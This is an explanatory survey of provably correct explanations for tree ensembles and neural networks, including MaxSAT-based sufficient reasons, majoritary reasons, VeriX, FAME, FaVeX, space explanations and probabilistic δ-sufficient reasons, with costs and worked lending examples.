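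A MaxSAT solver searches for values that satisfy every hard clause and maximize the total weight of the soft clauses satisfied. Here the hard clauses describe the trees and the fixed features, and the soft clauses' weights come from the scores at the leaves. For each rival class, the solver maximizes that class's score minus the predicted class's score. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed features are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

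The researchers' example is an XGBoost model that identifies three species of iris, with two trees per species. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, setosa scores 0.723 and the other two species score about −0.4. If petal length is fixed and the other features can vary, setosa still scores 0.723, versicolor can reach at most 0.641 (0.361 from one tree and 0.280 from the other), and virginica stays at −0.416. Petal length is therefore a sufficient reason for predicting setosa.

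The solver can stop before finding the exact maximum if it finds an input for which a rival wins or proves that no such input exists. It also reuses conflicts found in earlier queries.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets with 50 trees per class and depths of 3 or 4. It took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most. The SMT method computed the same explanations in 16.7 seconds on average, but its slowest case took nearly 25 minutes. The averages for five of the datasets show how much the cost varies:

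| Dataset | Features | Classes | Tree depth | Clauses in MaxSAT formula | MaxSAT (seconds) | SMT (seconds) | Anchors (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 2 | 3 | 3,652 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 26.2 |
| Spambase | 57 | 2 | 4 | 9,652 | 10.1 | 42.8 | 6.7 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 10 | 3 | 60,198 | 4.0 | 29.5 | 13.9 |
| Vowel | 13 | 11 | 4 | 102,611 | 11.9 | 60.5 | 11.9 |
| Texture | 40 | 11 | 3 | 82,625 | 24.7 | 150.9 | 51.5 |

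### What makes an ensemble expensive

The number of features determines how many queries the deletion algorithm may need, but it predicts the total time poorly. Sonar has the most features in the table and the shortest MaxSAT time. Formula size isn't a reliable predictor either, since Spambase took nearly as long as Vowel even though its formula has less than a tenth as many clauses.

For each query, the solver may have to rule out every class other than the predicted one. This takes one optimization for a model with two classes and up to ten for Texture and Vowel. Successive counterexamples often lead to the same class, so Izza and colleagues reduce the work by choosing the order in which the solver tries the other classes.

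Depth matters because each extra level can double the number of leaves, from at most 16 in a tree of depth 4 to 256 in a tree of depth 8. Adding trees or making them deeper also tends to introduce more thresholds for continuous features such as income, and each new threshold adds a variable and splits an interval in two. In boosted trees, nearly every leaf also has a different score, so the solver can't treat leaves as interchangeable votes.

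Images combine several of these difficulties. Each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so the deletion algorithm could need 784 queries with nine optimizations each, or 7,056 optimizations in all. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) report in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that the best MaxSAT method for tree ensembles took more than 3,000 seconds on average to explain one MNIST image. They conclude that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale to ensembles with more and deeper trees.

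Their remedy is to train a different kind of model. In a rule ensemble, each rule adds a score when all its conditions hold (for example, "petal width is above 1.75"). Each path through a tree is also such a rule, so a tree ensemble can contain a huge number of them, whereas the developer of a rule ensemble sets the number in advance. The simpler structure also let the researchers replace optimization with a yes-or-no question for a SAT solver, which checks whether another class can win. On MNIST, explanations took about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate rule ensembles and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones, so much of the speedup came from using less accurate models.

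### Faster reasons that may include too much

A program can also keep the original model and look for a sufficient reason that is easier to find. The simplest choice for a random forest is the direct reason, which lists every feature tested on the input's paths through the trees that voted with the majority. For the second heart patient, the direct reason contains arteries, chest pain and circulation, the features tested in trees 1 and 3, although chest pain alone is enough.

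*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called a majoritary reason. This is a set of features that fixes the votes of more than half the trees, each considered separately, and that loses this property if any feature is dropped. The deletion algorithm can find one in polynomial time because each query only requires counting the trees whose votes are still certain.

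For the second patient, the only majoritary reason is {chest pain, circulation}. The absence of chest pain fixes the output of tree 1, and poor circulation is needed to fix the output of tree 3. The explanation is correct, but it presents poor circulation as part of the reason for predicting a healthy heart, even though circulation makes no difference once chest pain is absent.

A majoritary reason thus still absolutely guarantees the decision, but it may include unnecessary features. Audemard and colleagues prove that, for some forests of three or more trees, every majoritary reason has arbitrarily many more features than any sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped.

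Their experiments on 15 datasets were more favorable to majoritary reasons, which were usually slightly smaller than the subset-minimal sufficient reasons found by a solver. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers tried 50 random orders for each majoritary reason and kept the shortest result, while the solver produced one sufficient reason.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason was nearly always too slow. With a limit of ten minutes per input, the search succeeded for only ten inputs, all from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Finding a smallest majoritary reason is easier, though still NP-hard. The solver found them for a forest of 25 trees that predicts whether students get jobs, but not for one of 85 trees that distinguishes images of the digits 4 and 9 using 5,000 features. For that forest, stopping the search after ten seconds still gave correct reasons that were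 much shorter than the subset-minimal ones.

For boosted trees, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*, define a similar substitute, the tree-specific explanation. With some features fixed, the program finds the lowest score that each of the predicted class's trees can give and the highest score that each of a rival's trees can give. The fixed features pass the test if

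> sum of the lowest scores for the predicted class > sum of the highest scores for the rival

for every rival. Petal length passes in the iris example, since 0.723 is greater than 0.641. As with majoritary reasons, the program stops when no feature can be dropped without failing the test. CRIL, the computer science laboratory in Lens that developed the method, gives a linear-time procedure for finding these extreme scores.

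The test can keep features that the explanation doesn't need, because it adds up extreme scores that may never occur together. Suppose a lender refuses loans with a negative total score, and an applicant's fixed features contribute −3 points. One tree adds 2 points for loans under $10,000, and another adds 2 points for loans of $10,000 or more. The test adds the maximum from each tree and gets a total of +1, so it keeps loan size in the explanation. But any loan gets points from only one of the two trees, so the true total is always −1 and loan size is irrelevant.

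With a hundred such pairs, each testing a different feature, the explanation could contain a hundred unnecessary features. As with majoritary reasons, there is no general limit on the number of unnecessary features. Someone who needs a subset-minimal reason can start from the tree-specific explanation and use an exact solver to remove the features that are still unnecessary. Audemard and colleagues found that this took less computation than starting from all the features.

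### Exact reasons for loan decisions

These results matter for lending because loan records are tabular, and tree ensembles often outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, as Izza and colleagues note. Boosted trees are common in the industry. A loan decision has only two classes, approve or refuse, so each query has to consider only one alternative class. A typical application also has far fewer features than an image. Exact explanations are therefore realistic for many lenders, but the tests used 50 shallow trees per class, so they don't establish how long explanations would take for a model with many hundreds of deep trees.

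Length may be a bigger problem than time. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, a 2024 paper, compares explanations of random forests on several datasets, including Australian credit data. Sufficient reasons for the credit decisions took 0.12 seconds on average but contained 38 conditions, each a single comparison such as "income is below $40,000". Direct reasons contained 139. Anchors averaged only 2.5 conditions, but it took 16 seconds and did not prove that they were sufficient. Several conditions may concern the same feature, and a program could merge them into one range. Even then, the explanation may be far longer than the short list of principal reasons that a US lender has to give a rejected applicant.

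A sufficient reason also guarantees only the predicted class, not the model's score. Two applicants can both be certain of refusal while one scores just below the threshold and the other far below it, and a lender may use the score to set an interest rate or a credit limit. *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, published in 2026, addresses this gap with explanations for a model's confidence. TreeSHAP, a popular method for dividing a tree ensemble's score among the features, does not identify a set of features that guarantees that score.

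Audemard, Bellart and colleagues extend sufficient reasons to numerical scores in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*. The user chooses an interval around the actual score, and the algorithm finds conditions that keep the score inside it. For an applicant with a score of 612, for example, a lender could ask which conditions guarantee a score between 600 and 620. Any reason that works for this interval also works for a wider one, which may allow a shorter reason as well. The lender therefore has to decide how much variation in the score to accept for a shorter explanation.

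## Neural networks: what can be proved and at what size

Unlike tree ensembles, neural networks have no thresholds that let a solver group a feature's values into a few intervals. Researchers have still progressed from explaining networks with a few dozen units to explaining one with about 230,000, partly by accepting proofs that cover fewer inputs and reasons that may include unnecessary features.

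### From all inputs to nearby ones

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the original definition of a sufficient reason, in which each free feature can take any value in its range. For a loan application, this covers every possible applicant. For an image, the free pixels could form any pattern, including random noise or part of another digit. *VeriX* argues that such reasons may be too coarse to be useful. Earlier work on text classifiers had let a free word change only to one of its nearest neighbors, and *VeriX* applied a similar limit to images.

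A distance-restricted reason has to hold only within a distance ε of the actual input. Work on images usually measures distance by the largest change in any single feature, so each free pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, ε = 0.05 allows a change of 5 percent of the range. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 could take any value from 88 to 112, and a black pixel could become at most very dark gray.

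A reason that is valid within this distance may fail outside it. Suppose a network uses only income and refuses everyone who earns less than $60,000. Income is scaled so that 1 stands for $200,000. With ε = 0.05, the income of an applicant who earns $40,000 can vary by $10,000, which is too little to reach the threshold, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for the refusal. With ε = 0.15, it can vary by $30,000, which is enough to cross the threshold, so income becomes the reason. The proof for ε = 0.05 is correct but useless to the applicant, as in the case where applicant B could change only one fact.

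The same thing happens with images. If no change within ε can reverse the decision, the reason is empty, and *VeriX* recommends a larger ε. If a change to any single pixel can reverse it, the reason is the whole image. Between these extremes, the size of the reason depends heavily on ε. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues found that the average reason for a handwritten digit had 59 pixels with ε = 0.007, 153 with ε = 0.010 and 219 with ε = 0.012. In whole brightness steps, the smallest of these values allows a change of one step and the largest allows three, and a person would hardly notice either.

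For the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, the same researchers reduced ε to 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Such a file can't store a change that small, so apart from the original image, the proof covers only inputs that the file can't represent.

### VeriX and VeriX+

*VeriX* combined the distance restriction with the deletion algorithm and a standard verifier. For each pixel in the reason, it also saved the counterexample that the verifier found, which is an altered image that the network classifies differently. The user gets these images with no extra computation.

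Its leading example is a handwritten "2". The reason includes many of the white pixels that form the digit, but also some black background pixels. The researchers suggest that the network needs the bottom stroke to rule out a "7", and needs parts of the left and middle to be black to rule out a "0" or a "3". This is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. Because ε is small, no black pixel can turn white, so the proof shows only that faint changes to these pixels, combined with faint changes to the free ones, can reverse the decision.

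Wu and colleagues' improved system, VeriX+, reduced computation time by as much as 90 percent on MNIST digits by ranking pixels better and batching queries. But both systems depended on verifiers that scale poorly to large networks. According to De Palma and colleagues, these methods could compute provably minimal reasons only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, they could prove that a reason was sufficient, but not that every pixel in it was necessary.

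### Explaining a reduced network first

Bassan and colleagues make each query easier by running it on a smaller network whose range of outputs is certain to contain the original's output. They illustrate this with a network that has three features, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden units:

> h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)
>
> h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃)
>
> score for class 1 = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃
>
> score for class 2 = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10

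For the input (0, 1, 1), the hidden units output 3, 3 and 6. Class 1 then scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2.

Suppose we fix x₂ and x₃ and let x₁ vary. The first two hidden units can then output anything from 3 to 5, and the third anything from 6 to 7. To build the smallest possible network, we merge all three into one unit that can output anything from 3 to 7 and give it the sum of their outgoing weights. Class 1 then scores between 4 × 3 = 12 and 4 × 7 = 28, and class 2 between 7 × 3 + 10 = 31 and 7 × 7 + 10 = 59. These ranges are wider than the original network's, but class 2 still always scores higher, so {x₂, x₃} is sufficient.

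If only x₃ is fixed, the merged network is too crude:

| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 range | Class 2 range | Does this prove sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃ | Original | 15–22 | 46–55 | Yes |
| x₂, x₃ | All three units merged | 12–28 | 31–59 | Yes |
| x₃ | Original | 8–22 | 37–55 | Yes |
| x₃ | All three units merged | 4–28 | 17–59 | No |
| x₃ | First two units merged | 8–22 | 37–55 | Yes |

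Refinement fixes this by splitting some of the merged units. Here, separating the third unit from the other two is enough to complete the proof, and the network still has one fewer unit than the original.

Bassan and colleagues call {x₃} minimal, but this depends on how the program computes the ranges. Subtracting one score from the other gives class 2 a lead of 10 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃, which is never below 10. Class 2 wins for every possible input, so the empty set is sufficient. The program doesn't detect this because it computes each class's range separately. With nothing fixed, the ranges 0–22 and 10–55 overlap, so it keeps x₃.

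The full method starts with a network reduced to 10 percent of its original units. When a proof fails, the program runs the apparent counterexample through the original network. If the decision really changes, the feature stays in the reason. If not, the program enlarges the reduced network by another 10 percentage points and tries the proof again. Merging works best when many units behave alike, such as when a group of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, all produce values close to 1. In practice, the program handles merged units more carefully than in the example, adding the range of their possible contributions directly to the next layer.

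Queries run faster on smaller networks. For the traffic-sign network, an average query took 1.9 seconds at 10 percent of the original size and 15.7 seconds at 90 percent. The full explanation took 2.8 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when every query used the original network. The average explanation time fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10.

Both approaches test the features in the same order and eventually reach the same reason, so the benefit is speed. Speed matters most when someone stops the computation early. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per traffic sign, the reasons averaged 231 pixels with the reduced networks and 502 with the original network.

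On a network that guides a taxiing aircraft, the researchers' method took 36 seconds per image, compared with the 8,815 seconds that the *VeriX* team had reported for the same architecture. Most of this 250-fold difference probably has other causes, such as a different verifier, because the method cut the time by only 36 to 56 percent in controlled tests where nothing else varied. On a small benchmark of medical text, it saved only 0.05 seconds out of 0.71, because the network had few nonlinear units to merge.

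### FAME: freeing many features with one bound

FAME, developed by Boumazouza and colleagues, keeps the original network but replaces exact answers with bounds that are fast to compute. It uses the group test described earlier for the lender, except that the limits on each feature's effect come from linear bounds on the network's output.

If the input t of a ReLU unit can vary from −1 to 1, its output lies between zero and the line (t + 1)/2. A program can replace every unit whose input could be positive or negative with such lines and combine them through the layers to get a linear bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. The bound always holds, but it may be loose. At t = 0, for example, the upper line gives 0.5 although the unit outputs 0, and such gaps accumulate in deep networks.

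Let aᵢ be the bound on rival i's lead at the actual input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to the bound by varying within its allowed range. A set A of features can then go free all at once if

> aᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over the features j in A) ≤ 0, for every rival i.

Boumazouza and colleagues call this a batch certificate. In the three-feature network above, class 1 trails class 2 by 31 points at the input (0, 1, 1). Freeing x₁ can add nothing to class 1's score relative to class 2, freeing x₂ can add at most 2 points, and freeing x₃ can add at most 19. The total is −31 + 21 = −10, so class 1 still trails and all three features can be freed. The certificate finds the empty reason that the other calculation missed because it bounds the difference between the classes instead of bounding each class separately.

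The goal is to free as many features as possible without letting the sum of their cᵢⱼ exceed the limit −aᵢ for any rival i. With only two classes there is one limit, so the program can free the features with the smallest cᵢⱼ first. With more classes, finding the largest set is NP-hard, and FAME uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it calculates what share of each limit the feature would use, then frees the feature whose largest share is smallest.

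Suppose two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing feature p uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, q uses 7 and 4, and r uses 3 and 3. The largest share of either budget that each feature uses is 40 percent for p, 70 percent for q and 30 percent for r. The greedy rule frees r first and then p, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. It can't also free q, because the first total would reach 12, which is over the budget of 10. In tests with a single round of selection, the greedy rule came within about nine features of the best possible set on average and ran 9 to 12 times faster than an exact search.

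One round is often not enough, because bounds computed with every pixel allowed to vary may be too loose to free any of them. FAME therefore starts by assuming that at most m pixels change at once, without specifying which ones. This gives tighter bounds, which FAME can use to free a batch of up to m pixels. It then recomputes the bounds, letting the freed pixels and a limited number of others vary, and repeats the process until it can free no more batches. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels with a search like the one in VeriX+.

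The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, with ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs (GTSRB). The averages leave out images for which no change within ε could reverse the decision. Sizes are measured in features.

| Network | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time | FAME size | FAME time | Features still in doubt | Size after exact check | Total time with exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
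| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s | 44 | 224 | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s | 104 | 114 | 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s | 12 | 333 | 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s | 220 | 322 | 138.1 s |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME found smaller reasons than VeriX+ in one twenty-fifth of the time. Smaller reasons were possible because a subset-minimal reason isn't necessarily the smallest possible.

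The "features still in doubt" column measures how far FAME's reasons could be from true minimality. After FAME finishes, a program frees each remaining feature in turn and searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the feature must stay. The rest might be unnecessary, so their number is the worst-case gap. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, the gap was 220 features out of 322. An exact verifier then checked those features and removed none, but this extra step took about 130 seconds. Across the four networks, exact checking removed between zero and nine features on average. The reasons were therefore close to minimal, but establishing this required the slow exact check.

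On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's reasons were larger than those from VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute such cases to FAME's weaker bounds. When FAME can't certify a batch, it uses those bounds to test features instead of an exact verifier. However, the exact check at the end removed almost no features, so the extra size seems to come from which features FAME freed earlier, not from unnecessary ones it left in.

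Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a convolutional network in which some connections skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. With ε set to two brightness steps, one round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took an average of 32 minutes per image on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers report a lower average, 241, for the complete procedure across the full dataset. Its extra steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images. By either average, the reason contains more than half of the pixels, and no exact check has established how many of them are necessary.

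### FaVeX: recording what the verifier couldn't settle

Exact verifiers have a similar problem when they run out of time. For the nine-feature network described earlier, which De Palma and colleagues trained on breast cancer data, the standard procedure returned x₆, x₇ and x₉ without showing that x₇ and x₉ were unsettled. Their new algorithm, FaVeX, can label such features "unknown".

Instead of fixing x₇ at its actual value after the timeout, FaVeX lets it keep varying while it tests the remaining features, which leaves more room for counterexamples. With x₇ free to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both x₈ and x₉:

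| Procedure | Can vary | Counterexample found | Verifier gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | x₁–x₅, x₈ | x₆ | x₇, x₉ |
| FaVeX with unknowns | x₁–x₅ | x₆, x₈, x₉ | x₇ |

Both results are sufficient reasons. De Palma and colleagues regard the second as more informative because it settles all but one feature. They treat features with counterexamples as more important to the decision than the unknown ones. x₈ illustrates a weakness in that ranking. The standard procedure had already proved that x₈ can vary if x₆, x₇ and x₉ stay fixed, so not every sufficient reason includes x₈. The new counterexample shows only that x₈ can help to reverse the decision when x₇ also changes.

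The researchers call a reason of this kind verifier-optimal. It is minimal only relative to a particular verifier, which can't prove that any further feature may vary. If the verifier always reached an answer, the reason would be subset-minimal in the usual sense. With a stronger verifier or a longer time limit, the same image and network could have a different verifier-optimal reason.

The new definition makes a large difference on the 230,000-unit network, which has seven layers and 17 million parameters. For CIFAR-10 images, standard reasons took more than seven hours each to compute and contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The verifier found no counterexamples for these pixels, so it was unknown whether any of them was necessary. Verifier-optimal reasons were almost the same size, at 733 pixels, but took 1.8 hours each, and the verifier found counterexamples for 467 of the pixels.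 They took less time because a counterexample ends a query early, whereas an undecided query runs until the verifier stops without an answer.

FaVeX also narrows its search for counterexamples by starting from the altered image that came closest to reversing the decision in the previous query and changing only the newly freed feature. On a traffic-sign network with 100 units, this and the other improvements reduced the average time for a standard reason from 477 seconds with binary search to 30 seconds. On the largest network, they roughly halved the time for a digit.

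Computation times for digits rose steeply with the size of the network:

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Type of reason | Images tested | Average size (of 784 pixels) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 units | 20 | 0.10 | Standard | 100 | 71 | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 units | 100 | 0.20 | Standard | 100 | 83 | 48 s |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 0.25 | Verifier-optimal | 10 | 255 | 613 s |
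| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 0.25 | Verifier-optimal | 3 | 457 | 4,447 s |

We can't attribute these differences to network size alone, because ε, the type of reason and the number of images also change. The two larger networks were also trained to resist small changes to their inputs, which makes them easier to verify. Three images are too few for a reliable average. The unit counts for the convolutional networks are for color images, which are slightly larger than the digits.

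That training also affects the choice of ε. The developers trained the large digit networks to keep their decisions for changes of up to 0.2. Wherever this succeeded, the reason for any ε up to 0.2 would be empty. De Palma and colleagues set ε to 0.25, which allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from black to white. A person could easily see this change, so these proofs cover a more meaningful set of images than proofs for ε = 0.01.

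*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent advances in verifiers and considers α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on the value of every unit, the state of the art. But De Palma and colleagues already used an implementation of that method, and they describe their largest network as small compared with those in many real applications. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also says that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, although the specially structured networks it studies need far fewer queries.

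### Do several hundred pixels explain anything?

When a reason contains 457 of a digit's 784 pixels, changes within ε to the other 327 provably can't alter the decision. This guarantee is precise, but a picture with more than half its pixels highlighted does little to explain why the network classified the digit as a "4". De Palma and colleagues agree that standard reasons for their large networks are often too big to be meaningful.

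They respond by separately highlighting the pixels that have counterexamples. In one of their examples, these pixels cover only a small part of the image and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. The improvement is smaller on average, with 207 pixels still highlighted for digits and 467 for CIFAR-10 images, nearly half of each photograph. The number also depends on the order in which the program tests the pixels. Other orders raised the CIFAR-10 average to between 513 and 729 pixels.

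Bassan and colleagues defend minimal reasons because of what these reasons leave out. For a traffic sign with a forward arrow, their reason includes the edges of the arrow but not its interior, which shows that the network doesn't need the interior to recognize the sign. They also measured how much of each reason fell inside a box people had drawn around the sign. On average, 93 percent of the pixels in their reasons were inside the box, compared with 60 percent for Anchors. This suggests that the proven reasons are better at locating the object, though a high percentage is easier to reach if the sign fills most of the picture.

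A large reason may also be useful even if nobody looks at its pixels. Wu and colleagues found that the size of a reason helps to detect wrong predictions and images unlike those in the training data. A hospital could, for example, use the size to decide which scans a doctor should check again. It would then be using the reason to measure the network's reliability rather than to explain a decision to the patient.

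Part of the difficulty comes from using pixels as features. A single pixel means nothing to most people, unlike "income" or "age". A network that assesses loans from 20 such facts gives reasons that are easier to read, and no reason can contain more than 20 features.

### Space explanations: proving regions instead of fixed values

Every sufficient reason so far fixes features at exact values. If a patient is 54 years old and age is part of the reason, the proof doesn't apply to an otherwise identical patient of 55. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, proposed proving a whole region instead. A space explanation for a class c is a formula φ such that

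> if φ(z) is true, then f(z) = c, for every possible input z.

The formula can combine features, and it needs no ε because it covers the full range of inputs. Take applicant A, whom the lender refused for inadequate income and a poor payment history. The sufficient reason {I, H} covers the four possible applicants who share both facts. The formula "I = 0 and H + D ≤ 1" also guarantees refusal. It means that the applicant has inadequate income and lacks a clean history, low debt, or both. It covers six applicants, including the original four, and expresses a relationship between history and debt that a list of fixed features can't.

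A region can become too general, however. The largest possible space explanation for A's refusal is the lender's own rule, 3I + 2H + 2D + L < 5, which covers all nine applicants whom the lender refuses. For a neural network, the equivalent formula would be as hard to understand as the network itself.

To find a region, Labbaf and colleagues start with two statements. One gives the actual values of all the features, and the other describes the network and specifies that its output is a different class. A solver proves that the two statements can't both be true. From this proof, Craig interpolation extracts a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and involves only the features. Every input in the region defined by this statement must therefore receive the same class as the original. Different interpolation algorithms produce smaller or larger regions from the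 same two statements. The smallest possible region contains only the original input.

One test used a network with one layer of 50 units that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. A standard sufficient reason over the full range of values fixed about eight features, and took 13 solver queries and 0.08 seconds. A space explanation took one query and 0.04 seconds, and did not require any feature to keep its exact value. But it contained 51 inequalities on average, many more than a doctor could take in. Removing inequalities until all the rest were needed reduced the number to about six and took another eight seconds. On the more complex networks for obesity and handwritten digits, this step did not finish within two hours per dataset.

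For digits, the network had a single layer of 200 units, and each explanation took about ten seconds. Most of the interpolation algorithms returned 209 inequalities on average, while one that aims for especially large regions returned more than 67,000. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are often too complicated to read. They suggest concentrating on two features at a time and fixing the rest at the patient's actual values. A doctor can view the resulting region on an ordinary graph, but it again applies only to patients who match the original patient in every other feature. One such graph shows the network predicting high risk for greater age and lower blood pressure. This pattern describes the network's behavior and may not be medically sound.

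Image size and network depth also affect the computing time of space explanations and distance-restricted reasons differently. When the researchers enlarged digit images from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, the time for a space explanation stayed fairly stable, while the time for *VeriX* rose steeply because it makes one query per pixel. When they added layers to the network, space explanations slowed down much more than *VeriX*, probably because the general-purpose solver used to compute them lacks the shortcuts that specialized verifiers use for neural networks. The researchers tested at most four layers of 50 units and left convolutional networks for future work.

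## Guarantees based on sampling

Sufficient reasons are often too long to use because a single exception rules out a shorter one. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give an extreme example in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. A model adds up points for 1,000 yes-or-no features and answers yes at 1,250 points or more. The first feature is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth one. If all 1,000 features are true of an input, every subset-minimal sufficient reason contains 251 features, the first and 250 others. An explanation with only the first feature is almost as reliable when the other 999 are set by tossing coins. About 500 of them will be true, twice as many as needed, so the model answers yes with a probability above 0.999999.

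A δ-sufficient reason tolerates such exceptions. As a formula, the condition on the set S of fixed features is:

> Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z = x on S ) ≥ δ, for z drawn from a distribution D.

With yes-or-no features and D uniform, each free feature is a fair coin toss, and δ = 1 gives back the ordinary sufficient reason.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, used random forests on 17 datasets to measure how much shorter explanations become when they no longer have to be certain (δ = 0.95). On German credit data, the average length fell from 12.3 features to 3.2. On records of released prisoners, it fell only from 7.9 to 5.8. It hardly changed, from 6.8 to 6.4, on an artificial dataset where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, because changing one relevant feature there always reverses the answer. The shorter explanations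 also took longer to compute, at 5.4 seconds for a German credit decision compared with 0.36 seconds for an explanation that is certain.

### Adding a true fact can weaken a reason

With only applicant A's inadequate income fixed, the lender refuses in seven cases out of eight. If we also fix A's low debt, two features remain free, and the lender approves if both are good, which happens in one case out of four. The probability of refusal therefore drops to 3/4. Fixing A's long employment as well lowers it to 1/2.

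The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity, which means that fixing more features never weakens a reason. Here is the algorithm on A's case with δ = 0.85:

| Query | Features still fixed | Probability of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free I | H, D, L | 1/2 | Keep I |
| Free H | I, D, L | 1/2 | Keep H |
| Free D | I, H, L | 1 | D stays free |
| Free L | I, H | 1 | L stays free |

The algorithm returns {I, H}, although {I} alone reaches 0.875. It tested payment history (H) while A's two favorable facts were still fixed, which made H seem necessary. A second pass would remove H.

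Repeated passes can also stop before reaching the smallest set of features. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, describe a tree with three yes-or-no features that answers yes unless exactly two of them are true. For an input where all three are true and a threshold of δ = 0.6, freeing any one feature leaves the other two fixed as true, so the answer is yes only half the time and the algorithm keeps all three. The empty set also meets the threshold, because with nothing fixed the tree answers yes for five of the eight possible inputs (0.625), but the algorithm can't reach it by deleting one feature at a time without first falling below 0.6.

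A program may therefore have to consider removing many combinations of features at once. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree, unless P = NP. For absolute reasons, the same task takes only polynomial time. The hardness proof starts from a list of conditions such as "a or not b", with some variables set and the rest random. It is NP-hard to decide whether some of the set variables can be made random without lowering the expected number of satisfied conditions. The proof builds a tree that outputs yes with a probability equal to the expected share of satisfied conditions, so finding a subset-minimal reason for the tree's decision would also solve the problem about the list.

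That proof treats δ as part of the input, so it leaves open whether the task is also hard for one fixed value such as 0.95. Finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is hard for every fixed δ, and accepting a reason that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the problem easier. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small and very reliable reason from trees where even mildly reliable reasons need almost every feature.

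If a change from 0 to 1 can never turn an approval into a refusal, as with the lender, repeated passes do end in a subset-minimal reason. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove the same for every model that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, provided the features are independent. Failures can also be rare in practice. Izza and colleagues cite experiments on ordinary decision trees in which 99.8 percent of the reasons that allowed no single deletion were also subset-minimal.

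### Checking a reason is easier than finding one

Computing the exact probability for a given set is #P-hard even for a perceptron. Estimating it is simple. A program fixes the features in S, draws the others at random, runs the model, and records how often the decision stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples n that keeps the estimate within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most α:

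> n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this comes to 738 samples. For ε = 0.01, it comes to 18,445, because a fivefold gain in precision takes 25 times as many samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the model. Running a network 738 times is feasible even if it has 230,000 ReLU units and a verifier can't settle a single query about it.

If none of the n samples changes the decision, then with 95 percent confidence, exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the inputs. This is because n samples all miss exceptions of probability p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n. After 738 samples with no exceptions, the limit is 0.4 percent. Supporting the figure of 0.999999 above would take about three million such samples. No number of samples brings the limit to zero, and random sampling will almost never find the rare, carefully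 chosen counterexamples that a verifier looks for.

The arithmetic also assumes that someone chose the set before drawing the samples. A search tests many sets, and some may pass by luck. Izza and colleagues therefore divide the allowed chance of error among all the checks. With the 21 features of the German credit data, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 overall, each check needs 1,347 samples instead of 738, and a full pass through the features runs the model about 28,000 times.

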